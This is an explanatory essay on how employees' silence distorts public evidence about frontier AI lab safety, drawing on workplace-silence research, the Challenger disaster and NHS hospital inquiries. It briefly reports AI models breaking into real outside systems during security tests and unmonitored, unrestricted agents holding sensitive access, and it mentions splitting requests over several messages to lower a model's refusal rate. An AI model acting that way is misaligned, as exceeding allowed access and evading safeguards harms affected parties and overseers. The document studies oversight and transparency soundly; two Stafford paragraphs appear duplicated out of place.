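# How Insider Silence Distorts the Public Evidence on Frontier AI Risk

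## What can outsiders know about safety inside AI labs?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, develop the most capable general AI models. They test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend. They also check whether the safeguards around a model work. The staff who do this work see the raw results and hear the arguments about what they mean, while outsiders see only what the company or an employee shares.

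Legislators write rules based on the public evidence, and scientists outside the labs use it to judge how dangerous the technology is. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the labs held substantial non-public information about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their protective measures. They said the labs had only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

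This raises two questions. The first is how much, and in which direction, missing insider knowledge biases what outsiders believe about a lab's safety. Missing reports probably often make a lab look safer than it is, but they can make it look more dangerous if alarmed staff talk and contented staff say nothing. The second question is which measures have a measurable effect on whether insiders speak. Many rules, hotlines and laws seem likely to encourage them, but there is evidence that far fewer actually do.

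### Who decides what the public sees

The labs write most of the public record. A lab publishes a system card alongside a new model to report the results of its capability and safety tests. A risk report is longer and argues for a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a series of numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists limitations. A safety framework is a standing policy on which catastrophic risks the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. In all three, the company chooses the tests, the results to publish and the wording.

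*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly scoring of how open AI developers are, found that companies tend to publish their risk evaluations but give limited detail on method and limited means of reproducing the results. It conjectures that this is because big companies want to avoid an especially low ranking but gain little from a high one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. These scores rate documents, and a lab may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. But many companies had hedged their promises about serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as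 appropriate", so an outsider can hardly catch them breaking those promises. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that the companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

Company documents can still contain damaging admissions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights a rather bad one from Anthropic's August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists other admissions, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic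 deserves some credit for publishing these failures, but readers don't know how many there were in total, so they can't tell what share the company disclosed.

Incident disclosures depend on how thoroughly a company searches for incidents as well as on its candour. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts, and that staff found a fourth incident in August while assembling material for an outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The July disclosure could be incomplete without anyone keeping quiet, because the company had not yet found the fourth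 incident. This is only one case, but it suggests that preparing records for outside review may help a company find incidents it has missed.

That evaluator was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. The contract determines who controls an outside evaluator's report, and METR's contracts have varied considerably within a single year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and private information. The companies could redact non-public facts about themselves but could not veto the report. Any participant could also leave silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left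 out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under tighter terms when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. Access has since widened. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

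Governments now require some disclosure. Under California's SB 53, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must submit their frameworks to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, rather than to the public. Both regimes also require incident reports. Companies write all these filings themselves, on topics set by the legislature or regulator.

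The remaining sources do not depend on the company's consent. The signatories of a staff letter decide what goes into it, within the limits of their contracts and what they dare to say. Six of the thirteen who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously, and the letter describes kinds of risk but reports no test results. People who resign also decide what to say when they leave, perhaps with shares in the company at stake. A leaker picks the document, and a journalist picks which passages to publish. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over records it would never volunteer, but the lawyers ask for what bears on their dispute, which may have little to do with safety, and a judge can keep the records sealed.

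### Three points at which a concern can stop

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or embedded evaluator with non-public knowledge of a lab's work. Suppose an engineer works at a lab that is about to release a model. According to the draft system card, the model refuses 99% of requests for help with dangerous work on pathogens. She reruns the test with each request spread over several messages, and the model refuses only 80%. She is not sure what to make of this, because her script may have a bug, or the colleague who designed the original test may have had a good reason to leave out multi-message requests.

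The engineer may not tell her manager about the second test. Researchers who study workplaces use *voice* to mean raising a problem, concern or idea with someone who could act on it, and *silence* to mean withholding a concern one has. A colleague who never ran the second test has nothing to report, so is not silent in this sense. People keep concerns to themselves for reasons that range from fear to a belief that speaking up would change nothing. If the engineer stays silent, the company prints 99% in good faith, and an investigator who questioned the executives would find that they were sincere and had hidden nothing.

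The engineer might instead tell her manager, and the company might still not publish the result. The manager might decide that the new test is unrealistic, promise to look into it after the launch, or understand the problem and prefer the better number. The engineer has spoken up, but the public still doesn't know. A redaction in an outside evaluator's report stops information at the same point, because people in charge already know and the company decides whether to release it.

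Finally, she may not tell anyone outside the company. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation, so her talk with the manager might already count. But if the company has decided not to publish the result, it will become public only if she reports it to a regulator, a journalist or some other outsider. Two kinds of contract restrict what she can say. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids her to share specified information, such as the 80% figure. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts, so after leaving she could not call the published system card shoddy.

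The signatories of the 2024 letter objected to both, and added that ordinary whistleblower protections are a poor fit because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. The engineer's company may well have broken no law. Speaking up could also hurt her career. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which covers cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, found that speaking up harmed the whistleblower's career prospects in 43 to 57% of them. Over 90% of these whistleblowers were insiders. The sample comes from public lists of notable cases, so it includes only people who spoke up and drew attention, and nobody who considered speaking up but stayed silent.

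The three failures look the same to outsiders because in each case the system card shows 99%, as it would if the engineer had never found anything. But they are different, and evidence about one does not apply to the others. The result comes out through the company only if she tells someone there and the company publishes it. She can bypass both steps by going to a regulator or a newspaper. So the public can know little about a lab where everyone talks freely to managers, and a single employee who quits can reveal what a very secretive lab has withheld.

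The same goes for remedies. Training managers to listen might help the 80% figure reach her manager. A legal duty to publish affects what happens after that, but it doesn't help if the result never reached the people who fill in the forms. Protection against retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm for raising a concern) could help her inside or outside the company, depending on which disclosures it covers.

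It also matters how definite the original claim was. If the company had written that its model "generally refuses" dangerous requests, the engineer's 80% figure would not have contradicted it, and she would have had much less to report.

### Secrecy with a good reason

Labs have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, including trade secrets, security arrangements that would be easier to defeat if everyone knew them, technical details that are dangerous in themselves, and records about private people. In the engineer's case, the company would be right not to publish the exact sequence of messages that got past the model's refusals, since that would be close to instructions for repeating it, but it could still publish the 80% figure.

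Anthropic, in explaining its arrangements with evaluators, gives two reasons for confidentiality: some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Even the signatories of the staff letter accepted an exception for trade secrets, and agreed that staff should go first to the board, regulators or an independent body once an adequate anonymous process exists. However, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that intellectual property protection often hides crucial information, and treats this as the most important reason to take whistleblowing in AI seriously.

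*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends a fairly standard compromise for information about how labs govern themselves, in which the public gets summaries while regulators and trusted third parties get sensitive detail over secure channels. The public then has to trust the third party instead of the company, and the third party has to keep secrets too. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and restricting knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by codename.

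A company can have a good reason to withhold information and still, by withholding it, change what a reasonable outsider would believe about the risk. The clearest recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason and quite possibly a safety reason as well, but the redactions leave readers with little means of checking METR's conclusions.

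The wording of a public summary can also affect what outsiders conclude. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two, but conceded in the private version that it might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The numerical difference is small, but the public version left out how unsure the company was. Outside reviewers with access can partly correct such omissions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

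How well readers can judge the evidence depends largely on whether they know that something is missing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so a reader can at least be less confident in the result. METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face was more open. Cotra, who worked on it, says that the team withheld its prompts and code but published enough for a careful reader to interpret the findings about as well as she can. If the engineer never mentions her 80%, readers get no notice that it is missing. Her company could not list it among the redactions, because nobody else there knows it exists.

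## Why do employees who see a problem stay silent?

Most employees have probably kept a concern from a boss. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people in full-time jobs, and 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought important. Some of these issues were ordinary, such as a colleague who spent three hours at the opera when he should have been working. The engineer with the 80% result has a more serious concern, but she could be staying silent for much the same reasons.

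### How a whole organisation falls silent

In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken summarise a model they published in 2000 to explain why, in some organisations, nearly everyone keeps quiet about important problems. They call this organizational silence and trace it to the organisation's structure and its managers' beliefs.

The model starts with managers' fear of negative feedback. People generally avoid criticism or find reasons to dismiss it, and managers find it especially threatening when it comes from subordinates. Managers also often believe, though they rarely say so, that employees are self-interested and untrustworthy, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation while dissent should be avoided.

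Managers who believe all this have little reason to ask staff what they think. So decisions move to the top, nobody surveys staff systematically, and staff have few ways to pass information up. A manager with these beliefs may also assume that an employee who objects to a reorganisation feels threatened by it or hasn't understood it. When such managers do want feedback, they tend to ask people who already agree with them.

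Employees then work out together what it all means, often from second-hand information. If someone dissents in a meeting and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion, colleagues may connect the two events and repeat the story until everyone believes that critics get punished. Similarly, a few ignored suggestions can convince people that management ignores all suggestions. The staff end up with a shared belief that speaking up is dangerous or futile, which may be exaggerated or false.

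Managers hear few complaints and may conclude that everyone agrees and things are going well, so errors persist. Employees who feel shut out also become less committed and less trusting, which seems to confirm what managers already believed about them.

This explanation is plausible, and research on how people handle criticism supports parts of it. But Morrison and Milliken give little evidence for the whole chain. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. This doesn't show that managers' fears or beliefs were the cause. Their other main evidence comes from interviews with working MBA students, who could describe their own silence but not what their managers were thinking.

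### What the interviews found

Milliken and colleagues recruited the 40 interviewees from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university, offering a raffle for a restaurant gift certificate. The interviewees worked in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and had been in their current jobs for four years on average. Each interview lasted 25 to 45 minutes. About half of the interviewees said they generally felt comfortable speaking to their bosses about problems, 23% said they did not, and the rest said it depended on the person or the issue.

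Interviewees were counted among the 34 out of 40 if they had withheld even one concern, so someone who had raised 99 concerns and withheld one would be included. The study therefore doesn't measure the reporting rate, meaning the probability that a problem known to insiders is reported to a given audience. The interviewees were also fairly young and had volunteered for a study about speaking up. The researchers thought that MBA students would like to see themselves as outspoken, which would make the figure too low if anything.

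More interviewees mentioned staying silent about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%) than about any other topic. Problems with how the organisation worked, or ideas for improving it, came up for 35%, ethical or fairness issues for 20%, and harassment or abuse for 17.5%.

Of the 40 people interviewed, twelve said they stayed silent because they feared a negative label such as "troublemaker", eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought that speaking up would achieve nothing, nine feared retaliation such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight worried about harming someone else. The researchers ranked these reasons by percentage, but each was given by only one more person than the next, so the order means very little. Interviewees could give several reasons. Thirteen also mentioned their own inexperience or low rank, and twelve mentioned a hierarchical or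 unsupportive organisation.

The study suggests that formal punishment is only one fear among several. One woman at a consulting firm said she was worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family". Milliken and colleagues propose, admittedly as speculation, that once an employee is labelled a "troublemaker", colleagues trust her less and stop including her in discussions. She would then get less information and cooperation, do her job worse, and end up with a poor record. If this is right, a law against dismissing people who raise concerns would not address much of what they fear, because these losses can happen without a dismissal.

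### Fear and futility need different remedies

Employees may stay silent because they expect punishment or because they expect to be ignored. In a simple model, an employee speaks up only if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that speaking changes anything, *B* is how much she values that change, and *C* is what she expects to lose by speaking. Expecting punishment raises *C*, and expecting to be ignored lowers *p*.

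Suppose *B* is 100. If *p* is 1% and *C* is 20, the employee stays silent, because *pB* is only 1. Legal protection that cuts the cost to 5 doesn't change her decision, but she speaks if a manager persuades her that the chance of a response is 30%. If *p* is already 30% but *C* is 50, she also stays silent. Raising the chance to 40% isn't enough to change that, but cutting the cost to 5 is. An anonymous hotline can reduce the cost of speaking, but it won't do much for staff who think nobody acts on the messages.

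Real people don't calculate this neatly. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more readily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. *p* also depends a great deal on the organisation. *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence* (Huang, 2023) uses "contextual voice efficacy" to mean how far an organisation allows staff to be heard and acts on what they say. An employee who thinks speaking up is pointless may be right about her workplace.

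Powerlessness plausibly contributes to both problems, since someone with little power has less chance of changing anything and more to fear from an angry boss. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. In these studies, people who felt they had little power relative to others at work were more likely to withhold concerns, but the effect was much weaker when they saw their supervisor as open to input. This is fairly encouraging, because a supervisor can become more open without anyone changing the hierarchy.

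Some evidence suggests that apathy may be more common than fear as a reason for silence, according to *The Bridge*, a publication of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. The 2003 interviews can't show which is more common, because ten people mentioned futility and nine mentioned retaliation.

### Rules that nobody has tested

An employee can be afraid to speak up even if no one at her current job has given her a reason to be. Detert and Edmondson's *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) examines people's rarely questioned assumptions about when it is unsafe or out of place to raise something at work. In the first of its four studies, based on interviews at a large corporation, such beliefs seemed to make people reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company.

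A reader's blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five beliefs:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will harm your career.

Each of these is sometimes good advice. The engineer might reasonably want to check her script for bugs before telling anyone about the 80%. But if she also thinks she has to fully explain the discrepancy, she may still be working on it when the model comes out.

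People who follow such a rule rarely find out whether it is true. Someone who never goes over her boss's head doesn't learn how the boss's boss would have reacted. She may also have learned the rule before she took the job. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, describes these beliefs as something employees absorb from dealing with authority over time. *‘Be a Model, Not a Critic’*, citing Detert and Edmondson, says that employees typically rely on these beliefs rather than on formal systems when deciding whether to speak. So many employees could behave as before even if their company introduced an excellent reporting policy.

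People can also misjudge what their colleagues think. In pluralistic ignorance, each person has a private doubt and takes the others' silence for agreement. Suppose the engineer goes into a launch meeting thinking there is a 50% chance that any given colleague shares her doubts about the test. Nobody objects. If she assumes that a doubtful colleague would speak up nine times out of ten, she should lower her estimate for each silent colleague to about 9%. But if doubtful people actually speak up one time in ten, the correct estimate is about 47%, barely lower than before the meeting. She has overestimated how freely other people speak, even though she has stayed silent about her own doubts.

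It isn't clear how often pluralistic ignorance occurs between colleagues. In the 2003 interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had stayed silent suggested that others knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had heard this in private conversations. The researchers counted unclear answers as "no", so a few of the other eight may have been unsure what their colleagues thought. In these workplaces, managers were the most likely to mistake silence for agreement. Pluralistic ignorance is probably more common where staff can't easily discuss their concerns with each other, for instance on a confidential project. Where everyone knows about the problem, they may all assume that somebody else has already told the boss.

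### When nobody is hiding anything

Information can also disappear on its way up an organisation without anyone deciding to withhold it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this when she studied the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, documents in the National Archives showed her that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedures, although she had expected to find that managers broke the rules under pressure to launch. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct.

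The Shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings, which kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. The design did not allow for any erosion, but the seals eroded on the second Shuttle flight. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the seal could tolerate more, and accepted the damage. That decision became a precedent for accepting the next case. Engineers gradually redefined a fault as normal, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

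NASA had several layers of review that might have caught the error. In *Changing NASA* (2006), a chapter in one of the agency's history volumes, Vaughan attributes their failure to what she calls structural secrecy, in which an organisation's structure conceals the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. The project engineers had concluded that the erosion was acceptable, and they reported that conclusion to their superiors. Each flight went through a formal, adversarial, four-tier review, but top administrators depended on the project groups for engineering information and analysis, and the review ratified the groups' decisions. Safety staff couldn't run their own tests and heard about a problem only if the engineers had defined it as serious. According to a summary of *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the division of labour and segmented information also kept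 anyone from assembling the whole picture.

The same could happen to the 99% in the draft system card. Suppose the colleague who designed the original test wrote in his notes that it covered only single-message requests. His team leaves this out of its summary to save space, the people who approve the release read the summary, and the number goes into the card without the caveat. Nobody here has been silent, and encouraging staff to speak up would do little good, since none of them thinks there is anything to report. Requiring a test's limits to always appear next to its result would help more.

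Besides structural secrecy, the Challenger case involved people who stayed silent about their concerns. On the eve of the launch, 34 people in three locations held a teleconference about the unusually cold forecast. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Normally engineers had to show a flight was safe, but this time managers asked them to prove it was unsafe. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the Shuttle took off at 36°F. Vaughan reports that the worried engineers pressed their case up to a point and then fell silent, discouraged and intimidated by the response. Other people had relevant information but didn't feel it was their place to speak, and nobody had told the safety staff about the call.

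Much of this happened again before the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that silent safety processes in the Shuttle programme had undermined oversight. So the two disasters are good evidence that structural secrecy exists, but it is hard to judge from them how much damage it does on its own.

### How well the theory holds up

Most evidence about silence is self-reported, which is hard to avoid because a concern that someone keeps to herself usually leaves no record. But an employee who resents her boss may report both that he never listens and that she withholds concerns, and the two answers will be correlated even if his behaviour has little to do with her silence. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since someone who has kept quiet for years may decide that speaking up was pointless anyway. Morrison, See and Pan's experiment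 is better evidence of causation, although participants in a laboratory aren't risking their careers.

The most important newer result is that speaking up and staying silent depend mostly on different things. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined the results of 162 papers and then followed employees for six months, partly to test for reverse causation. How much employees spoke up depended mostly on whether they thought they could have an impact, while how much they withheld depended mostly on psychological safety, the sense that one can speak without being punished or humiliated. *When is silence golden* (Hao and colleagues, 2022), another meta-analysis, similarly found that autonomy explained much of the variation in speaking up and psychological safety much of the variation in silence.

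This is compatible with the evidence that apathy is more common than fear, because a motive can be common without explaining the differences between people. If nearly everyone thinks that some complaints are pointless, that belief could account for a lot of silence without predicting which people are more silent. Hao and colleagues also found that results varied with the form of silence, so a single figure for "silence" may mix resigned and frightened people.

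Employees can speak up often and still withhold a lot. Someone might make ten suggestions about software tools and keep one worry about safety to herself. Morrison's *Employee Voice and Silence* (2022), a review of 158 papers, describes a finding that employees with more access to formal channels, such as suggestion boxes, used them for helpful ideas but became more selective, withholding anything that might disturb group harmony. A manager who counts suggestions could easily think staff are being candid when they are holding back concerns.

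In their original model, Morrison and Milliken predicted more silence where top managers come from cultures with high "power distance", meaning a strong acceptance of authority and hierarchy. A study of 33 countries, also covered in the review, found that power distance went with more silence out of resignation and more silence to protect other people, but found no link with silence out of fear. The prediction was therefore partly right, though fear may not be the reason.

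The standard questionnaires don't cover speaking up about misconduct, harassment or fraud, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in AI labs. In her review, Morrison counts only informal, voluntary, upward communication as voice and leaves out external whistleblowing. She calls ethical concerns the field's biggest blind spot. Much of this research is about offering suggestions or mentioning problems at work, and it may not apply to an employee who thinks her company is about to do something dangerous. Morrison also finds little practical guidance in the research on leadership, writing that it is "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders".

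Speaking up more does not always help, either. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* examines when speaking up helps or hurts a unit, and distinguishes voice that reaches leaders from voice that goes around them. A large number of reported problems can also make each one seem less serious, as the commission that investigated Challenger found with NASA's list of critical items. Extra reports may not correct the bias in whose concerns managers hear, since supervisors give more credit to higher-status employees even when lower-status employees speak up more often. According to Morrison's review, people who point out problems become more anxious, while people who make suggestions feel proud, so even a welcoming organisation may get more suggestions than warnings.

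### Predictions that any organisation could check

An organisation could fairly easily test the claim that employees exaggerate the danger of speaking up. It could ask staff what share of the people who raised a serious objection in the past three years then missed a promotion or left, and compare their guesses with personnel records. If staff guess 60% and the records show 20%, no higher than for similar colleagues who raised nothing, Morrison and Milliken are right about that workplace. If the records also show 60%, the fear is justified. Even a low figure wouldn't be fully reassuring, because the people who spoke up may have had the least to lose.

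An anonymous survey before a major decision could test whether managers mistake silence for consensus. Staff would say whether they had a concern they hadn't raised, and managers would guess how many did. If the model is right, managers will guess too low, and silence will be more common in organisations with many layers of hierarchy or a long-established top team, and perhaps in those that hire their top managers from outside. Asking employees to guess how many of their colleagues had unraised concerns would also measure pluralistic ignorance. Some frightened employees won't trust the promise of anonymity, so the survey could underestimate silence.

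Structural secrecy is the easiest explanation to check because nobody has to admit to anything. Someone could take twenty technical reports, follow each one through the summaries that managers and executives received, and count how many of the original caveats remained at each step. If most were dropped, and the people who wrote the reports discuss those caveats openly when asked, the problem is probably how the organisation summarises its work.

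By then bereaved relatives had been campaigning for more than a year. Francis concluded that the trust's board "did not listen sufficiently to its patients and staff". His separate 2015 review of whistleblowing led the NHS to appoint Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, who help colleagues raise concerns.

Many staff at Stafford also kept concerns to themselves because they thought complaining was pointless or feared for their jobs. A doctor told Francis's first inquiry that people who work in conditions like Stafford's for long enough either become "immune to the sound of pain" or leave. Staff who no longer notice that patients are suffering have no concern to withhold, which resembles what Vaughan found at NASA.

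## What did hospital inquiries find when staff concerns went unheard?

After a disaster in an English hospital, the government sometimes appoints a judge, barrister or senior clinician to find out what went wrong. The inquiry team reads minutes and emails and questions the staff, so it can compare what people inside the hospital knew with what outsiders could learn from only ratings and statistics. This comparison is much harder to make for AI labs.

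Four inquiries are especially useful. Ian Kennedy reported on children's heart surgery in *Learning from Bristol* (2001), and Robert Francis reported on Stafford Hospital in the *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013). The midwife Donna Ockenden published her final report on maternity care at Shrewsbury and Telford in March 2022. Lady Justice Thirlwall's report on the Countess of Chester Hospital, where the nurse Lucy Letby worked, came out on 15 September 2026.

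Staff in these hospitals often spoke up, whereas most research on silence is about people who kept a problem to themselves. A concern is *unspoken* if the person who has it tells nobody who could act on it, and *unheard* if they tell someone who could, but that person dismisses it, forgets it or puts it off.

### An anaesthetist in Bristol

The Bristol Royal Infirmary was one of nine centres that the government chose in the 1980s to perform heart surgery on babies. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, arrived in 1988 and soon noticed that operations took a long time and that many of the children died. In August 1990 he wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, about the death rate. Roylance was a doctor himself and thought clinical results were a matter for clinicians. According to Bolsin, James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons, rebuked him for writing. Wisheart later became medical director,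 so a complaint about his results made through the normal channels would have gone to him.

Bolsin collected figures with a colleague and took his worries to several senior doctors. In 1994 he gave data to an official at the Department of Health, who didn't read it. In January 1995, staff met the evening before an operation on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. Bolsin argued against going ahead, his colleagues disagreed, and the boy died during the operation. Outside experts reviewed the unit within weeks. Bolsin moved to Australia the following year.

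Kennedy estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies under one died after open-heart surgery in Bristol than would have died at a typical English unit. Parents had no way to know this. They knew the government had picked the centre treating their child, and reasonably took that as a sign of quality.

However, surgeons sent their results to a national register, and routine hospital statistics recorded the deaths. Kennedy described Bristol as "awash with data". But the Department of Health, the surgeons' professional body and the hospital each thought monitoring quality was somebody else's job.

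### A hundred incident reports at Stafford

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital went without food, water, pain relief or help to reach the toilet. The NHS trust, the public body that ran the hospital, had set out to save £10 million in 2006–07 and cut more than 150 posts. Staff could see the consequences on the wards. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, filed about a hundred incident reports. In 2007 she also complained that senior nurses were telling staff to falsify waiting times to meet the hospital's four-hour target. Colleagues threatened her, and she had relatives collect her from work because she was afraid to walk to her car.

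In February 2008 Monitor, a national regulator, made the hospital a foundation trust, a status meant for well-run organisations that had earned more independence. Outsiders had already had one strong warning, in April 2007, when Dr Foster, a company that analyses hospital data, published a standardised mortality ratio of 127 for the trust. This meant that 27% more patients died than the company's model predicted for patients of that kind. The trust's managers blamed the way the hospital coded its records. Such ratios do depend on coding, but this explanation gave the managers a reason not to examine care on the wards.

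The Healthcare Commission, which then regulated the quality of care, opened an investigation in March 2008 and published a damning report a year later. By then bereaved relatives had been campaigning for more than a year. Francis concluded that the trust's board "did not listen sufficiently to its patients and staff". His 2015 review of whistleblowing led the NHS to appoint Freedom to Speak Up Guardians to help colleagues raise concerns.

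Many concerns at Stafford also went unspoken. Some staff thought complaining was pointless or feared for their jobs. A doctor told Francis's first inquiry that people who work in such conditions for long enough become "immune to the sound of pain" or leave. Nurses who no longer notice that their patients are suffering have no concern to withhold. This loss of sensitivity resembles what Vaughan found at NASA.

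### Shrewsbury and Telford, where families did the counting

Ockenden's team examined the care of 1,486 families, mostly between 2000 and 2019, and concluded that 201 babies could or would have survived with better care. Her report contains no single warning, like Bolsin's letter, that shows when the trust knew about the problems. Staff described bullying and a "them and us" relationship between midwives and obstetricians, in which midwives hesitated to call a consultant even when a mother or baby was getting worse. When things went badly wrong, the trust sometimes used its own type of internal review instead of declaring a serious incident, which would have brought outside scrutiny.

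Outsiders heard mostly good news about the trust's maternity care. The local bodies that paid for it reviewed it in 2013 and considered it safe. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which had replaced the Healthcare Commission, inspected it in 2014 and rated it "good". The trust also won praise for its low rate of caesarean sections. Ockenden found that some mothers and babies were harmed because staff were too reluctant to perform them, so the low rate was partly a result of poor care.

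Rhiannon Davies and Richard Stanton lost their daughter Kate in 2009, and Kayleigh and Colin Griffiths lost their daughter Pippa in 2016. The two couples searched for similar cases and persuaded the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to order a review, which began in 2017 with just 23 cases.

In the last weeks before the Ockenden report was published, some staff withdrew their evidence because they feared being identified. Ockenden had no legal power to compel witnesses, whereas the other three inquiries did. The withdrawals are probably the most direct evidence of fear in any of the four cases. These staff had already overcome whatever first kept them quiet, and were speaking to a sympathetic outsider, in some cases about events from years before. The final report therefore leaves out things Ockenden had heard.

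Other trusts have had similar failures. In October 2022 Bill Kirkup, reporting on maternity care in East Kent, found that better care might have prevented 45 of the 65 baby deaths he examined. He also identified eight earlier occasions when the trust could have faced up to its problems. Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, reported that further inquiries into NHS care in Nottingham and Sussex were still going on in September 2026.

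### The consultants at the Countess of Chester

Juries convicted Lucy Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others on the hospital's neonatal unit between June 2015 and June 2016. She maintains her innocence. Dozens of scientists who question the evidence are backing her defence team, according to ABC News' *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies* (2026). The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a conviction back to the appeal court, is considering her case. Thirlwall did not review the convictions.

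Readers can judge how managers handled the doctors' concerns without deciding whether Letby was guilty. Thirlwall's finding that managers should have acted on a suspicion holds whether or not the suspicion was correct, but her conclusion that earlier action would have saved some of the babies largely assumes that somebody was attacking them.

According to Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby*, the unit where Letby worked had at most three deaths in any year from 2010 to 2014, then eight in 2015. By early July 2015 Stephen Brearey, the consultant who led the unit, had noticed that Letby was on duty for all three of the deaths in June. As deaths continued, he and other consultants grew more worried and raised the matter with the unit's nursing manager, and later with the medical director and the director of nursing. Those at a meeting in May 2016 discussed whether Letby might be incompetent or causing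 deliberate harm, and decided to wait and see. In late June two of a set of triplets died on consecutive days, and the consultants demanded her removal. A senior manager on call refused that evening, but in July the hospital moved Letby to administrative work.

The executives still did not call the police. They commissioned reviews, including one by the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, the professional body for children's doctors. Letby won a formal grievance about her removal, and the consultants apologised to her in writing after the executives told them to. The hospital contacted the police in May 2017, about 22 months after Brearey first noticed the pattern.

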